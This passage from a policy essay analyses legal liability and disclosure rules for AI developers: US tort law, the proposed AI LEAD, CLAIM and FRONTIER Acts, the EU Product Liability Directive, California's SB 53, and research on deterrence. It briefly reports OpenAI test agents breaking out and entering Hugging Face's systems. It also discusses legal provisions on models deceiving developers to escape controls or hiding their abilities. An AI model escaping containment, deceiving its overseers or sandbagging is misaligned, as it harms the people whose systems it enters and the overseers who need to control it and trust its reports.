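| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | The traditional rule covers only physical harm |
| Negligence | Courts seldom compensate purely financial loss |
| Federal hacking law | The law requires intent |
| State consumer protection law | It covers what OpenAI told the public, and does little for Hugging Face |

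The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking law, is the closest match for break-ins by AI agents. It lets some victims sue, and it counts the cost of investigating a break-in as a loss. But it punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. An AI agent is not legally a person, and a company whose agents escape may not have intended the break-in. The answer might change if staff saw the break-in and let it continue.

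Ramakrishnan discusses a hypothetical case very much like this one, in which a model keeps entering a company's online database. The model destroys nothing, but the company spends a lot of money working out what happened and protecting itself. He concludes that tort law currently gives the company no remedy, citing *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). In that case, the California Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim against a former employee who had sent thousands of unwanted emails to its staff, because he had not damaged its computers or stopped them from working.

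California's AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that an AI acted on its own, but it would not help Hugging Face, which would have no claim against OpenAI. Ramakrishnan proposes that judges create one by recognising a duty to take care that AI agents do not do things that would be crimes if people did them. Hugging Face would then have to show that OpenAI's containment was careless, and his proposed malfunction rule would let a jury infer this from the break-in. A judge could reach this result without new legislation, but no company could count on it.

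Iowa's suit includes a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, Bernard and Hendrix report. A ruling on that count could give the first indication of whether a state can use consumer law against a developer for an experiment that went wrong.

### The White House and Congress

The Trump administration wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, also thinks existing liability law works better than regulation.

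*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, based on Bloomberg interviews, that legal experts doubt existing law covers AI agents. They point to the hacking law's requirement of intent and to uncertainty over whether the developer or the deployer is to blame. Weil warned that current law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does what would be a crime if a person did it. If he is right, the administration's policy provides no incentive in the cases that worry senators most. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told companies to report incidents and repair the harm, and said it would not tolerate delay, but this warning does not give victims the right to sue.

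Two proposals in Congress would create a right to sue AI developers. Durbin and Hawley's 2025 Senate bill, the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, would let people sue in federal court for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express promise, or selling an unreasonably dangerous product. Individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could bring cases. Victims would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause.

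The bill would make a deployer liable as a developer if it substantially modified an AI system or deliberately misused it. Otherwise the deployer would usually drop out of the case, unless the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The deployer could then have to pay instead and try to recover the money afterwards. A hospital would therefore have a reason to ask whether its supplier could pay for a disaster, which few customers have to think about now.

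The bill would apply products liability to AI systems by statute, which would favour the victims on the question that OpenAI is contesting in Florida. It would cover any suit filed after it became law, even over earlier harm, so it could help people who were injured by a chatbot in 2025 and have not yet sued. States could keep stronger protections. The bill also counts a company that builds a system for its own commercial use as a developer. This definition might cover internal testing, which ordinary products liability does not, though Hugging Face would still have to prove a defect in unfinished, unsold agents.

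Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a draft from October 2026, addresses agents more directly. It would make it easier for outsiders to sue a developer whose agents harm them, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc reports that a developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care. Under that rule, which is close to Weil's position, Hugging Face would not have to prove that OpenAI's containment was careless. Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability, that it makes no allowance for an agent's benefits to outsiders, would also apply.

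Hawley wants developers to face the same liability as any other manufacturer. At the same hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the White House's voluntary accord, saying companies could stop feeling "morally bound". The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

### A suit to stop development

In every case so far, the plaintiffs have asked for money, penalties or changes to a product. But on 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. *Claims Journal* reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders, who have warned that the technology could threaten humanity.

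California's Unfair Competition Law suits this purpose because it lets a judge order a business to stop an unfair practice, though it doesn't provide damages. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that the practice cost them money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state supreme court decided that an organisation can meet this test by spending its own resources to counter the practice, so the nonprofits may have standing to sue.

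Persuading a judge to grant the order would be much harder. Judges sometimes restrain an AI company before harm occurs. For example, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that in April 2026 a San Francisco judge told OpenAI to keep one man's account suspended after his former girlfriend said that ChatGPT was feeding his delusions about her. That order protected a named person from a specific danger, placed almost no burden on OpenAI and lasted about three weeks before the next hearing. The nonprofits, by contrast, want a court to stop an industry because of a risk on which expert estimates vary widely. The companies will probably reply that a legislature should make that decision.

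Whatever happens to this suit, the executives' warnings are useful evidence because they make it hard for a developer to claim later that nobody could have foreseen a catastrophe.

### The European Union

European legislators have already classified software as a product in the revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), whose preamble treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while its 1985 predecessor continues to govern older ones. The new directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, much as American products liability does.

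Under the directive, a victim has to prove a defect, the harm and the link between them, but not carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose the evidence it has. The court must presume a defect if the company fails to comply, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use. These presumptions resemble the stronger version of Ramakrishnan's rule, because the company then has to disprove the defect. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

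If Adam Raine had lived in the EU and used a model released after the directive took effect, his parents could have relied on these presumptions. OpenAI could still have pointed to the preamble, which excludes information from the definition of a product and so raises the same difficulty as Conway's distinction between an app and the ideas in it. A company can also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless the member state has removed this defence. The defence could matter a great deal for models that even their developers do not fully understand.

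The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position would not be able to.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for suits based on negligence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission said in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European business that loses money to a runaway agent therefore has to rely on the negligence law of whichever country's rules apply.

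## Does liability make developers look for dangers or avoid knowing about them?

Wherever a victim sues, the case depends heavily on what the developer knew about its model and what it wrote down. Families who blame ChatGPT for a suicide want OpenAI's test results and its staff's warnings. A developer that expects such lawsuits might test more, to find faults before they hurt anyone, or test less, to avoid creating evidence that could be used against it.

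A test that reveals a danger can hurt a company in court by helping victims prove that the model can cause their kind of injury and by showing that managers knew of the danger when they released the model. If they consciously disregarded it, a jury can add punitive damages to the compensation. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that a company can also use a good testing record in its defence. OpenAI did so when it told the court in the Raine case that GPT-4o had passed thorough testing before its release. Ramakrishnan still thinks AI developers probably have more reason than most manufacturers to avoid looking for dangers, because agencies can press makers of cars and chemicals to test their products and no such agency regulates AI.

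### Chemicals that nobody tested

A regulatory agency may not be enough to make manufacturers look for dangers. In 1997, no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the thousands of chemicals sold under federal supervision. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), the law professor Wendy Wagner blamed this partly on tort law. A person who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical has to produce scientific research showing that the chemical can cause it. Victims can rarely pay for that research, and government laboratories test few chemicals, so a manufacturer that does no research can usually avoid liability.

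A manufacturer that tests its products may create evidence against itself. Some states protect companies whose testing was as good as the science of the time allowed, but Wagner considers this protection unreliable because the victim usually chooses where to sue and a jury may decide that the testing fell slightly short.

Wagner separates questions that science cannot answer from questions that nobody has paid to answer, and she objects that courts make victims bear the consequences of both kinds of ignorance. To show that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would have to feed it to three million animals and compare them with three million others. Developers face a similar limit with faults that appear once in a billion conversations. But they can cheaply find out whether a model will explain how to grow a known pathogen.

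A developer can profit from ignorance even without punitive damages. For example, suppose a new model has a 10% chance of containing a fault that would do $100 million of harm. A $1 million test would reveal the fault, and a $5 million repair would prevent 80% of the harm. On average, testing the model and repairing it if it is faulty would cost $1.5 million and prevent $8 million of harm.

Now suppose that victims can prove their case only 10% of the time if the company has not tested, but 50% of the time if they can use its test report. The company's expected liability is $1 million without the test. Testing and repair would cut the harm to a fifth but make victims five times as likely to win, so the company would spend $1.5 million and its expected liability would still be $1 million.

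If victims could prove their case 60% of the time with or without the report, the test would cut the company's expected liability from $6 million to $1.2 million, so the company would pay for the test. Wagner likewise makes an exception for injuries that appear at once or that only one product could have caused. A chat log is fairly good evidence linking a chatbot to a user's suicide, so lawsuits probably encourage developers to test how their models respond to suicidal users. They do much less to encourage testing whether a model can help write malware, because victims may never learn which model the attacker used.

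Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying because so much of the expertise about frontier models is inside the companies that build them, and few outsiders can investigate a danger if those companies don't.

### Making harm harder to trace

A developer can also choose a form of release that leaves less evidence. It can only keep logs when the model runs on its own servers. Ramakrishnan points out that if it publishes the weights instead, victims of an attack will find it much harder to show which model was involved.

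Suppose a hosted version of a model has a 1% chance of enabling a $500 million cyberattack, and victims could trace the attack to the developer half the time. An open version has a 4% chance of enabling the attack, but victims could trace it only 5% of the time. Expected harm is $5 million for the hosted version and $20 million for the open one. A strictly liable developer would expect to pay $2.5 million in damages if it hosts the model and $1 million if it publishes it, so the more dangerous release costs the developer less.

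Under negligence, a developer that hosts the model carefully owes nothing, while one that publishes it without a good reason still faces the $1 million. Negligence therefore gives the developer a reason to choose the safer release, but only if courts would judge publication careless, which they might not, given the benefits of open models.

Mackenzie Arnold (2023) considered making developers strictly liable for harm done with stolen model weights in *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the US Senate on behalf of the Institute for Law & AI. He warned that if the rule covered theft but not publication, developers might publish their weights to avoid liability, since freely available weights can't be stolen. His suggestions included protecting developers that follow approved practices, and imposing separate duties to test for dangerous capabilities and to report harm after release.

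Strict liability and negligence also discourage different kinds of knowledge. Research into the harm a model can cause is a greater legal risk under strict liability, because proof of causation is enough to make the company pay. Under negligence, records of ignored warnings and rejected precautions matter more. Those records can still hurt a company under strict liability, because jurors who think it behaved badly may award more for pain and suffering and may add punitive damages.

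Weil argues that strict liability encourages safety research. Wagner criticises a similar argument, made by Shavell in 1992, for assuming that victims can get information about the risk from somewhere other than the manufacturer. When they can't, a strictly liable company may owe more after doing the research than it would have owed without it, which is a problem for Weil's argument.

### What lawsuits bring into the open

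Lawsuits also force companies to hand over documents they already have, and the liability rule affects how much a trial reveals. When several countries considered reforming their medical malpractice laws in the 1990s, some doctors' organisations asked for strict liability, even though it would have made it easier for patients to win. Jacob and Shapira, in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022), explain that insurers pay the damages, but doctors' own reputations suffer. A negligence trial examines whether the doctor could have avoided the injury and how other doctors would have acted. A strict liability trial may establish only that the treatment caused the injury, from which future patients would learn little about the doctor.

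Jacob and Shapira conclude that negligence has an advantage the standard economic comparison misses. A company found careless may lose customers, employees and the trust of regulators. Customers can learn of the finding from journalists and consumer groups who read the court judgments.

Evidence from the car industry supports the idea that lawyers find dangers. *The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process* (Reynolds, 2017) examined safety recalls in the United States. According to a summary by the Center for Justice & Democracy, which campaigns to protect the right to sue, recalls that followed lawsuits were on average four times larger than others and mostly involved more dangerous defects. Lawyers may prefer to sue over widespread, dangerous defects, so the lawsuits may not have caused all of the difference. But the study also describes defects whose existence or extent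 regulators, the public and sometimes the manufacturers did not know until lawyers investigated.

Hemel (2016) argues in *Tort Law as a Public Good* that each side in a lawsuit has a strong reason to challenge the other's evidence, and that courts are further from interest-group politics than government agencies are. Without the chatbot suits, the public would probably not have heard the allegations about GPT-4o's testing.

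Settlements can keep information from the public. A defendant will often pay extra for secrecy and the victim has little reason to refuse, so Jacob and Shapira want judges to be more cautious about enforcing confidential agreements. Wrong verdicts can also mislead the public, but Jacob and Shapira reply that outsiders judging a complicated product without a trial usually know even less than a court.

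A court can order a company to produce its documents, but not the results of a test it never ran. The threat of having to hand over documents also gives companies a reason not to create them. In a negligence case, the victim's lawyer can partly make up for this by presenting the missing test as evidence of carelessness, but the victim still needs enough evidence to bring the case.

### Why silence does not give bad news away

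In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that companies will publish what they know without lawsuits or regulation. Suppose five developers have models with safety scores of 1 to 5, and customers pay more for a higher score. Each developer can publish proof of its score or stay silent. If all are silent, customers assume an average score of 3, so the developers with 4 and 5 publish. The average of the remaining three is 2, so the developer with 3 publishes, and then the one with 2 does. Only the developer with 1 has nothing to gain by publishing, and customers can infer its score from its silence.

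The argument depends on customers knowing that each developer has a score. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a company can keep bad news hidden if its silence might also mean that it doesn't know. Suppose each developer has only a 50% chance of having run the test. Customers would then value a model with no disclosed score at about 2.6, because many silent developers have not tested. A developer that knows its score is 1 or 2 can therefore benefit from staying silent.

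Publishing must also have few drawbacks for the developer. In this example, a developer with a score of 3 gains only 0.4 by revealing it, and the risk that its report will be used against it in court could easily outweigh that gain. Customers must be able to check the claim too, which few can do for a frontier model.

Finally, customers have to care about the information. Someone buying a coding assistant may want to know how often it makes mistakes. But whether it could help a stranger make a pathogen does not affect the buyer's work, so the developer can stay silent about that danger without losing the sale.

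Even sellers of simpler products do not disclose everything voluntarily. Alan Mathios (2000) studied salad dressings sold before and after American law made nutrition labels compulsory. Before the law, producers labelled low-fat dressings but left most of the fattier ones unlabelled. When labels became compulsory, the dressings with the most fat lost market share, so shoppers had evidently not fully inferred the fat content from the missing labels.

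Compulsory disclosure can also discourage testing. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that some companies may decide not to test if they must publish every result. A disclosure law therefore works better if it also requires the test, or at least makes companies admit when they haven't done it.

### What developers must now disclose

California chose disclosure over liability. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which Schwarcz and Wolff describe as focused on making companies liable for harm. A year later he signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the final bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called its approach "very light-touch".

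New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. The closest European equivalent is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

| Rule | Developers covered | What they must publish | Deadline for reporting an incident |
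|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | A safety framework (larger developers only), and a report on each new frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | A safety framework | 72 hours |
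| EU code, safety chapter | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Summaries of their framework and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce the risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a framework under SB 53 must explain how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased weights and governs its own use of its models. Large developers must also summarise, in their report on each model, the risk assessment and the part outside evaluators played. This helps with Dye's problem, because a large developer has to describe its assessment, which leaves less room to infer too much or too little from silence. But the law does not prescribe particular tests, so a company could still decide not to look very hard for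 dangers.

Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The public does not see these. The EU code similarly has developers send their full documents to the Commission's AI Office and publish only summaries. Confidential reports may be franker because victims' lawyers cannot readily read them, but they are less useful to customers, journalists and the people a model might harm.

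SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly. DLA Piper (2025) lists the four kinds:

- access to, or theft of, a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

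A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody died and the damage was far smaller. The agents were also in a test at the time. Unless the break-in met the fourth definition, OpenAI probably had no duty under SB 53 to report it. The EU code fits the incident better because it sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. However, it is less clear how the code applies to a model not yet on the European market.

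### Protecting employees who report

Employees often know about dangers that a company has not published. In 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who tell the authorities, or a manager able to act, that the company's activities pose a serious danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection also covers reports that the company has violated SB 53. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports, and the law firm ZwillGen notes that developers must tell employees about their rights.

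SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. The danger must also be catastrophic. If an OpenAI investigator had told the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter against the company's wishes, SB 53 would probably not have protected the investigator, because eight deaths fall far below the threshold.

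New York's labour law protects workers in any industry who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The EU's whistleblower directive covers reports that a company has broken the AI Act. Companies that sign the EU code also promise not to retaliate against staff who report systemic risks to the authorities.

Laws that protect whistleblowers make it harder to hide a danger that someone inside the company has found. They do little when nobody was assigned to look for dangers, and managers who fear a whistleblower might even prefer to keep the risk team small.

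### The first year of SB 53

The first prominent dispute over compliance with SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that under the company's own framework, this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

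OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was ambiguous. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model with strong hacking ability could also work independently for long periods, and it did not think this model could.

The dispute shows that outsiders can hold a company to what it publishes. Before SB 53, a company that broke a promise in its safety framework mainly damaged its reputation, but now it may also be breaking the law. However, a company that expects critics to compare its conduct with its framework has a reason to make fewer or vaguer promises. The news site Forkast reported in 2026 that the Future of Life Institute, in its index of AI companies, had warned that developers were quietly retreating from safety commitments. This incentive could explain the retreat, but so could commercial pressure.

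Frameworks also penalize companies for learning about dangers. If a company promises extra safeguards once its tests find a dangerous ability, each such finding makes the next release slower and more expensive. Wagner (2004) described the same problem in environmental law, where companies that discover they are doing harm can expect more regulation. The remedy is to have someone else run the tests, or to require the safeguards unless the company can show the ability is absent.

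It is hard to show that SB 53 has changed what developers do, because the leading ones published safety policies before it existed. Anthropic published its policy in 2023 and wrote a separate framework to comply with the law. This suggests that, at least at first, the law added paperwork more than it changed the policy.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation as well as after release. The request followed the Hugging Face break-in, and that accident probably explains it better than a year of publishing reports does. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. Both explanations could be true, and neither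 makes the proposed rule bad.

### Charging companies for what they failed to find out

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) did not replace tort law, and its text states that safety will also depend on developers taking due care. A legislature could therefore change the rules for lawsuits so that developers no longer benefit from not knowing about dangers.

In 1997, Wagner proposed changing who has to prove causation. If a manufacturer had not done a minimum set of tests, a court would presume that its product caused the victim's illness, provided the victim had been exposed to it and the link was plausible. The manufacturer could still win by proving otherwise. A company that had done the minimum would face the ordinary rules, and one whose comprehensive tests showed the product to be safe would be immune. She wanted to give companies five to ten years' warning.

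Courts have occasionally reached a similar result on their own. In *Elam v. Alcolac* (1988), a chemical plant had not recorded its toxic releases, so its neighbours could not show exactly what they had breathed. A Missouri appeals court allowed them to win anyway, because the company's conduct had made the proof impossible.

In the example of the $100 million fault, a presumption that raised the victims' chance of winning from 10% to 60% would raise the cost of not testing to $6 million. Testing and repair would cost the company $2.5 million, including the remaining liability, so it would test. For AI, someone would have to keep the list of minimum tests up to date, and a ten-year warning would be far too long. The presumption would also be hard to apply to malware, because any of several developers' models might have written it and the victim might not be able to show exposure to a particular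 one.

*When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) builds on another remedy, which the law professor Alexandra Lahav calls the knowledge remedy. A court would make the defendant pay for research into the harm its product may have caused. This could be appropriate when a developer's model has already shown signs of dangerous behavior, because the research would protect future users even if nobody could yet prove an injury.

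Ramakrishnan would increase the damages and leave the burden of proof largely unchanged. Under his first proposal, a developer that lost a lawsuit would owe extra damages if it had not discovered and disclosed the harmful incident, or had not taken reasonable steps to do so. Under another, it would owe extra if it had not employed competent and credibly independent outsiders to investigate that kind of risk periodically. The money could go to the victim or the government. A company could avoid the extra damages by looking for dangers and reporting them, so knowing about them would help it in court.

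The charge would have to be large. In the example, testing costs the company $2.5 million in total and not testing costs it $1 million, so a company that didn't test would have to pay more than 2.5 times the victims' losses before testing became cheaper. If victims could prove their case only 2% of the time, the company would have to pay more than 12.5 times their losses. An award that large could exceed the Supreme Court's limits on punitive damages, although courts might be more likely to uphold a penalty set in advance by statute and paid to the state.

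Extra damages are also useless against a company that a catastrophe has already bankrupted. For those cases, Ramakrishnan suggests making directors and officers personally liable if the company had not hired independent investigators. A director's savings would cover almost none of the harm, but the risk of losing them could persuade a board to pay for a far cheaper evaluation.

He thinks these proposals deserve consideration but doubts that they would be enough. They take effect only after someone has suffered harm, traced it to a developer and won a lawsuit, and there may not be time for that with the most serious dangers. He wants the law to require developers to investigate the risks of their models, and to give independent experts or officials the power to check that they have done it properly.

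## Do legal penalties change what companies do?

A duty to look for dangers changes a developer's conduct only if neglecting it costs more than performing it. The economist Gary Becker proposed the usual way to measure that cost in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Someone considering an offence compares the gain with the expected penalty, which is the size of the sanction multiplied by the chance that the authorities impose it. A 1% chance of a $100 million fine and a 50% chance of a $2 million fine both have an expected cost of $1 million.

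Becker inferred that a state can save money by catching fewer offenders and fining them more heavily. This works only up to a point for companies, because a fine can't take more than the company owns, and judges hesitate to ruin a business over an offence that did little damage. Becker also reported that people with experience of the courts commonly believe offenders respond more to the chance of punishment than to its severity.

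### The size of the fines

New York's RAISE Act caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. The law applies to companies starting at $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine can be at most 0.2% of a covered company's revenue. California's SB 53 sets the same limit for each violation, regardless of the company's size. Other state AI laws set smaller fines. Law360's *2025 State AI Laws Expand Liability Raise Insurance Risks* lists maximums of $15,000 a day under another New York law and $200,000 in Texas for a violation that can't be cured.

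Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had this power since August 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would count each day of a violation separately.

| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Share of revenue for a developer earning $10 billion a year |
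|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.01% |
| SB 53, each violation | $1 million | 0.01% |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting 120 days | $120 million | 1.2% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover, or €15 million if higher | 3% |

A developer's published safety framework might require extra safeguards that would delay a release by a month, at a cost of $30 million. SB 53 prohibits large developers from breaking their own frameworks. If the developer thinks it has a 25% chance of a $1 million fine, the expected penalty is $250,000, so a company that cared only about money would release the model on time. The fine would have to exceed $120 million to make the delay worthwhile. The EU's maximum fine for the company in the table, $300 million, would be enough, because the expected penalty would be $75 million. But if the chance of a fine fell to 5%, the expected penalty would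 be only $15 million.

The American fines are better at getting companies to publish documents than at getting them to keep the promises in those documents. Writing a framework costs little, and anyone can see when it is missing. Breaking a promise in it saves much more money and is harder to detect, yet the maximum fine is the same. The EU's rules also address detection, because a provider can be fined for withholding information or refusing to give the Commission access to a model for evaluation.

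The FRONTIER Act would also override state laws that impose new disclosure, auditing and incident reporting duties on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act among these laws. If the FRONTIER Act passed, its daily fines would replace the state fines, but ordinary tort law would still apply.

### What happened in other industries

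Senator Josh Hawley predicted in September that developers who knew they would be liable for their agents would "pay a little bit more attention" to training them (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). Nobody can test this on AI yet, because the laws are too new and there are too few companies. Economists have tested similar predictions on drivers, employers and manufacturers, with mixed results.

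In the 1970s about sixteen American states adopted no-fault car insurance. Injured drivers claimed from their own insurer and could sue the other driver only if the injury was serious. If liability makes people careful, road deaths should have risen in those states. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2004) compared all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998 and estimated that no-fault laws raised road deaths by about 6%. But in a study for the research organisation RAND, Loughran (2001) found no significant effect on fatal accidents.

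Driving is a hard test of the theory that liability deters carelessness, because drivers already risk their own lives in a crash and most no-fault laws left relatives free to sue over a death. A developer whose model harms strangers doesn't face the same physical danger and, in many cases, is unlikely to be sued, so liability could affect developers more than drivers.

The evidence on employers is more relevant because employers, like AI developers, decide how much to spend on other people's safety. In *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation*, Moore and Viscusi (1989) combined survey data on workers with federal counts of workplace deaths, and used differences in the benefits that states required employers to insure. They estimated that American workplace deaths would be over 20% higher without workers' compensation. Employers with more deaths usually paid higher premiums, so they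 had a financial reason to prevent them.

Older studies give mixed support to Trout's use of workers' compensation as a success story for insurance. In *Liability for Industrial Accidents*, Chelius (1976) found that deaths from machinery fell when states replaced negligence suits with compulsory compensation in the early twentieth century. But in *Liability Rules and Accident Prevention in the Workplace*, Fishback (1987) found that deaths in coal mines rose by roughly a fifth after the same reform. Miners earned more by digging faster, and better compensation made them a little less careful. The companies couldn't easily watch them because they worked out of their supervisors' sight. Strict liability for AI developers would carry the same risk wherever a hospital or user the developer can't see is best placed to prevent harm.

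Liability can also lead companies to stop an activity. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court recounted how suits over the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough grew from nine between 1978 and 1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew. The third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a compensation fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, and restricting suits against manufacturers.

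Suppliers of components can leave a market as well. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) studied what happened after faulty jaw implants bankrupted their maker around 1990 and patients sued DuPont, a chemical company that had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each one. Suppliers of such materials became reluctant to sell to implant makers, and innovation in implants fell sharply, while innovation in the materials did not. An AI developer might similarly refuse to serve hospitals if they provided a small share of its revenue but most of its legal risk.

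Both cases support Ramakrishnan's worry about losing benefits that a company isn't paid for. They are weaker evidence about a developer's main business, because DuPont could give up implants at almost no cost, whereas a company that sells access to a general-purpose model would lose most of its income by leaving the market.

### Whether fines work on companies

The most direct evidence on fines comes from studies of pollution. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, followed American pulp and paper mills that discharged waste into rivers. One additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Mills that had not been fined improved almost as much as the mill that had. Warnings and other non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

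The mills probably learned from the fine that the regulator meant to enforce the law, which raised the chance of punishment in Becker's formula. A first fine under SB 53 could have a similar effect on other developers, even at $1 million. The comparison is imperfect because few duties in AI law are as easy to check as the mills' were. The mills had to measure and report their own discharges against a numerical limit, so a regulator could find a violation by reading the form.

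Bad publicity might add to the cost of a fine, though how much seems to depend on whom the company hurt. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) estimates that companies that had falsified their accounts lost more than 7.5 times as much from damage to their reputations as from legal penalties. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) finds that companies that had broken environmental law lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, which leaves no sign of a further loss from bad publicity.

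Companies that deceive investors pay more to raise money, and companies that hurt customers lose business. A paper mill that pollutes a river faces neither penalty from the people downstream. A chatbot that harms teenagers is closer to the case of hurt customers, since parents can cancel a subscription. A model that helps someone attack a power station is closer to the paper mill, so the law would have to provide nearly all of the deterrence.

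Scholars disagree about whether lawsuits over defective products are worth having. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that for many widely sold products they are not. Buyers avoid dangerous goods and regulators set standards, so lawsuits may add little safety, and most victims already have some insurance. Polinsky and Shavell also assume that each dollar a victim receives costs about another dollar in legal and administrative expenses.

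In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied that the few empirical studies behind the argument cannot support so broad a conclusion, and that the argument relies too much on markets and regulators. Lawsuits help both by revealing what manufacturers knew. Goldberg and Zipursky also object to treating compensation as a kind of insurance payment, because they think a person wronged by a company is entitled to hold it to account, which a health insurer's cheque does not do.

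Polinsky and Shavell's case against product liability relies on customers and regulators to keep products safe, and frontier AI often lacks both protections. The strangers a model endangers are not its customers, and no American agency sets safety standards for it. Polinsky and Shavell's estimate of the cost of suing is still a reason not to use lawsuits for the small, frequent errors that customers can see and complain about.

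### A fine as a price

Becker's formula treats a fine like any other expense. Robert Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) distinguishes a price, which people pay for doing something the law permits, from a sanction, which they suffer for doing something it forbids. A road toll is a price. Strict liability works like a price on harm, while negligence works like a sanction for falling below a standard.

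When courts set damages too low, a company may drop a precaution under strict liability, which puts a price on harm, but still take it under negligence, which sanctions careless conduct. For example, a developer might be able to spend $2 million to cut its expected harm from $5 million to $1 million, while courts award only half the damages they should. Under strict liability, the precaution would save the developer only $2 million in damages, so it would have no clear reason to take it. Under negligence, the developer would expect to pay $2.5 million in damages without the precaution and none with it, so it would take it. Cooter therefore recommends sanctions where officials know what people ought to do but can't measure the harm, and prices where they can measure the harm better than they can judge the conduct. For the worst risks of frontier AI, officials can't measure the harm or judge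 the conduct very well.

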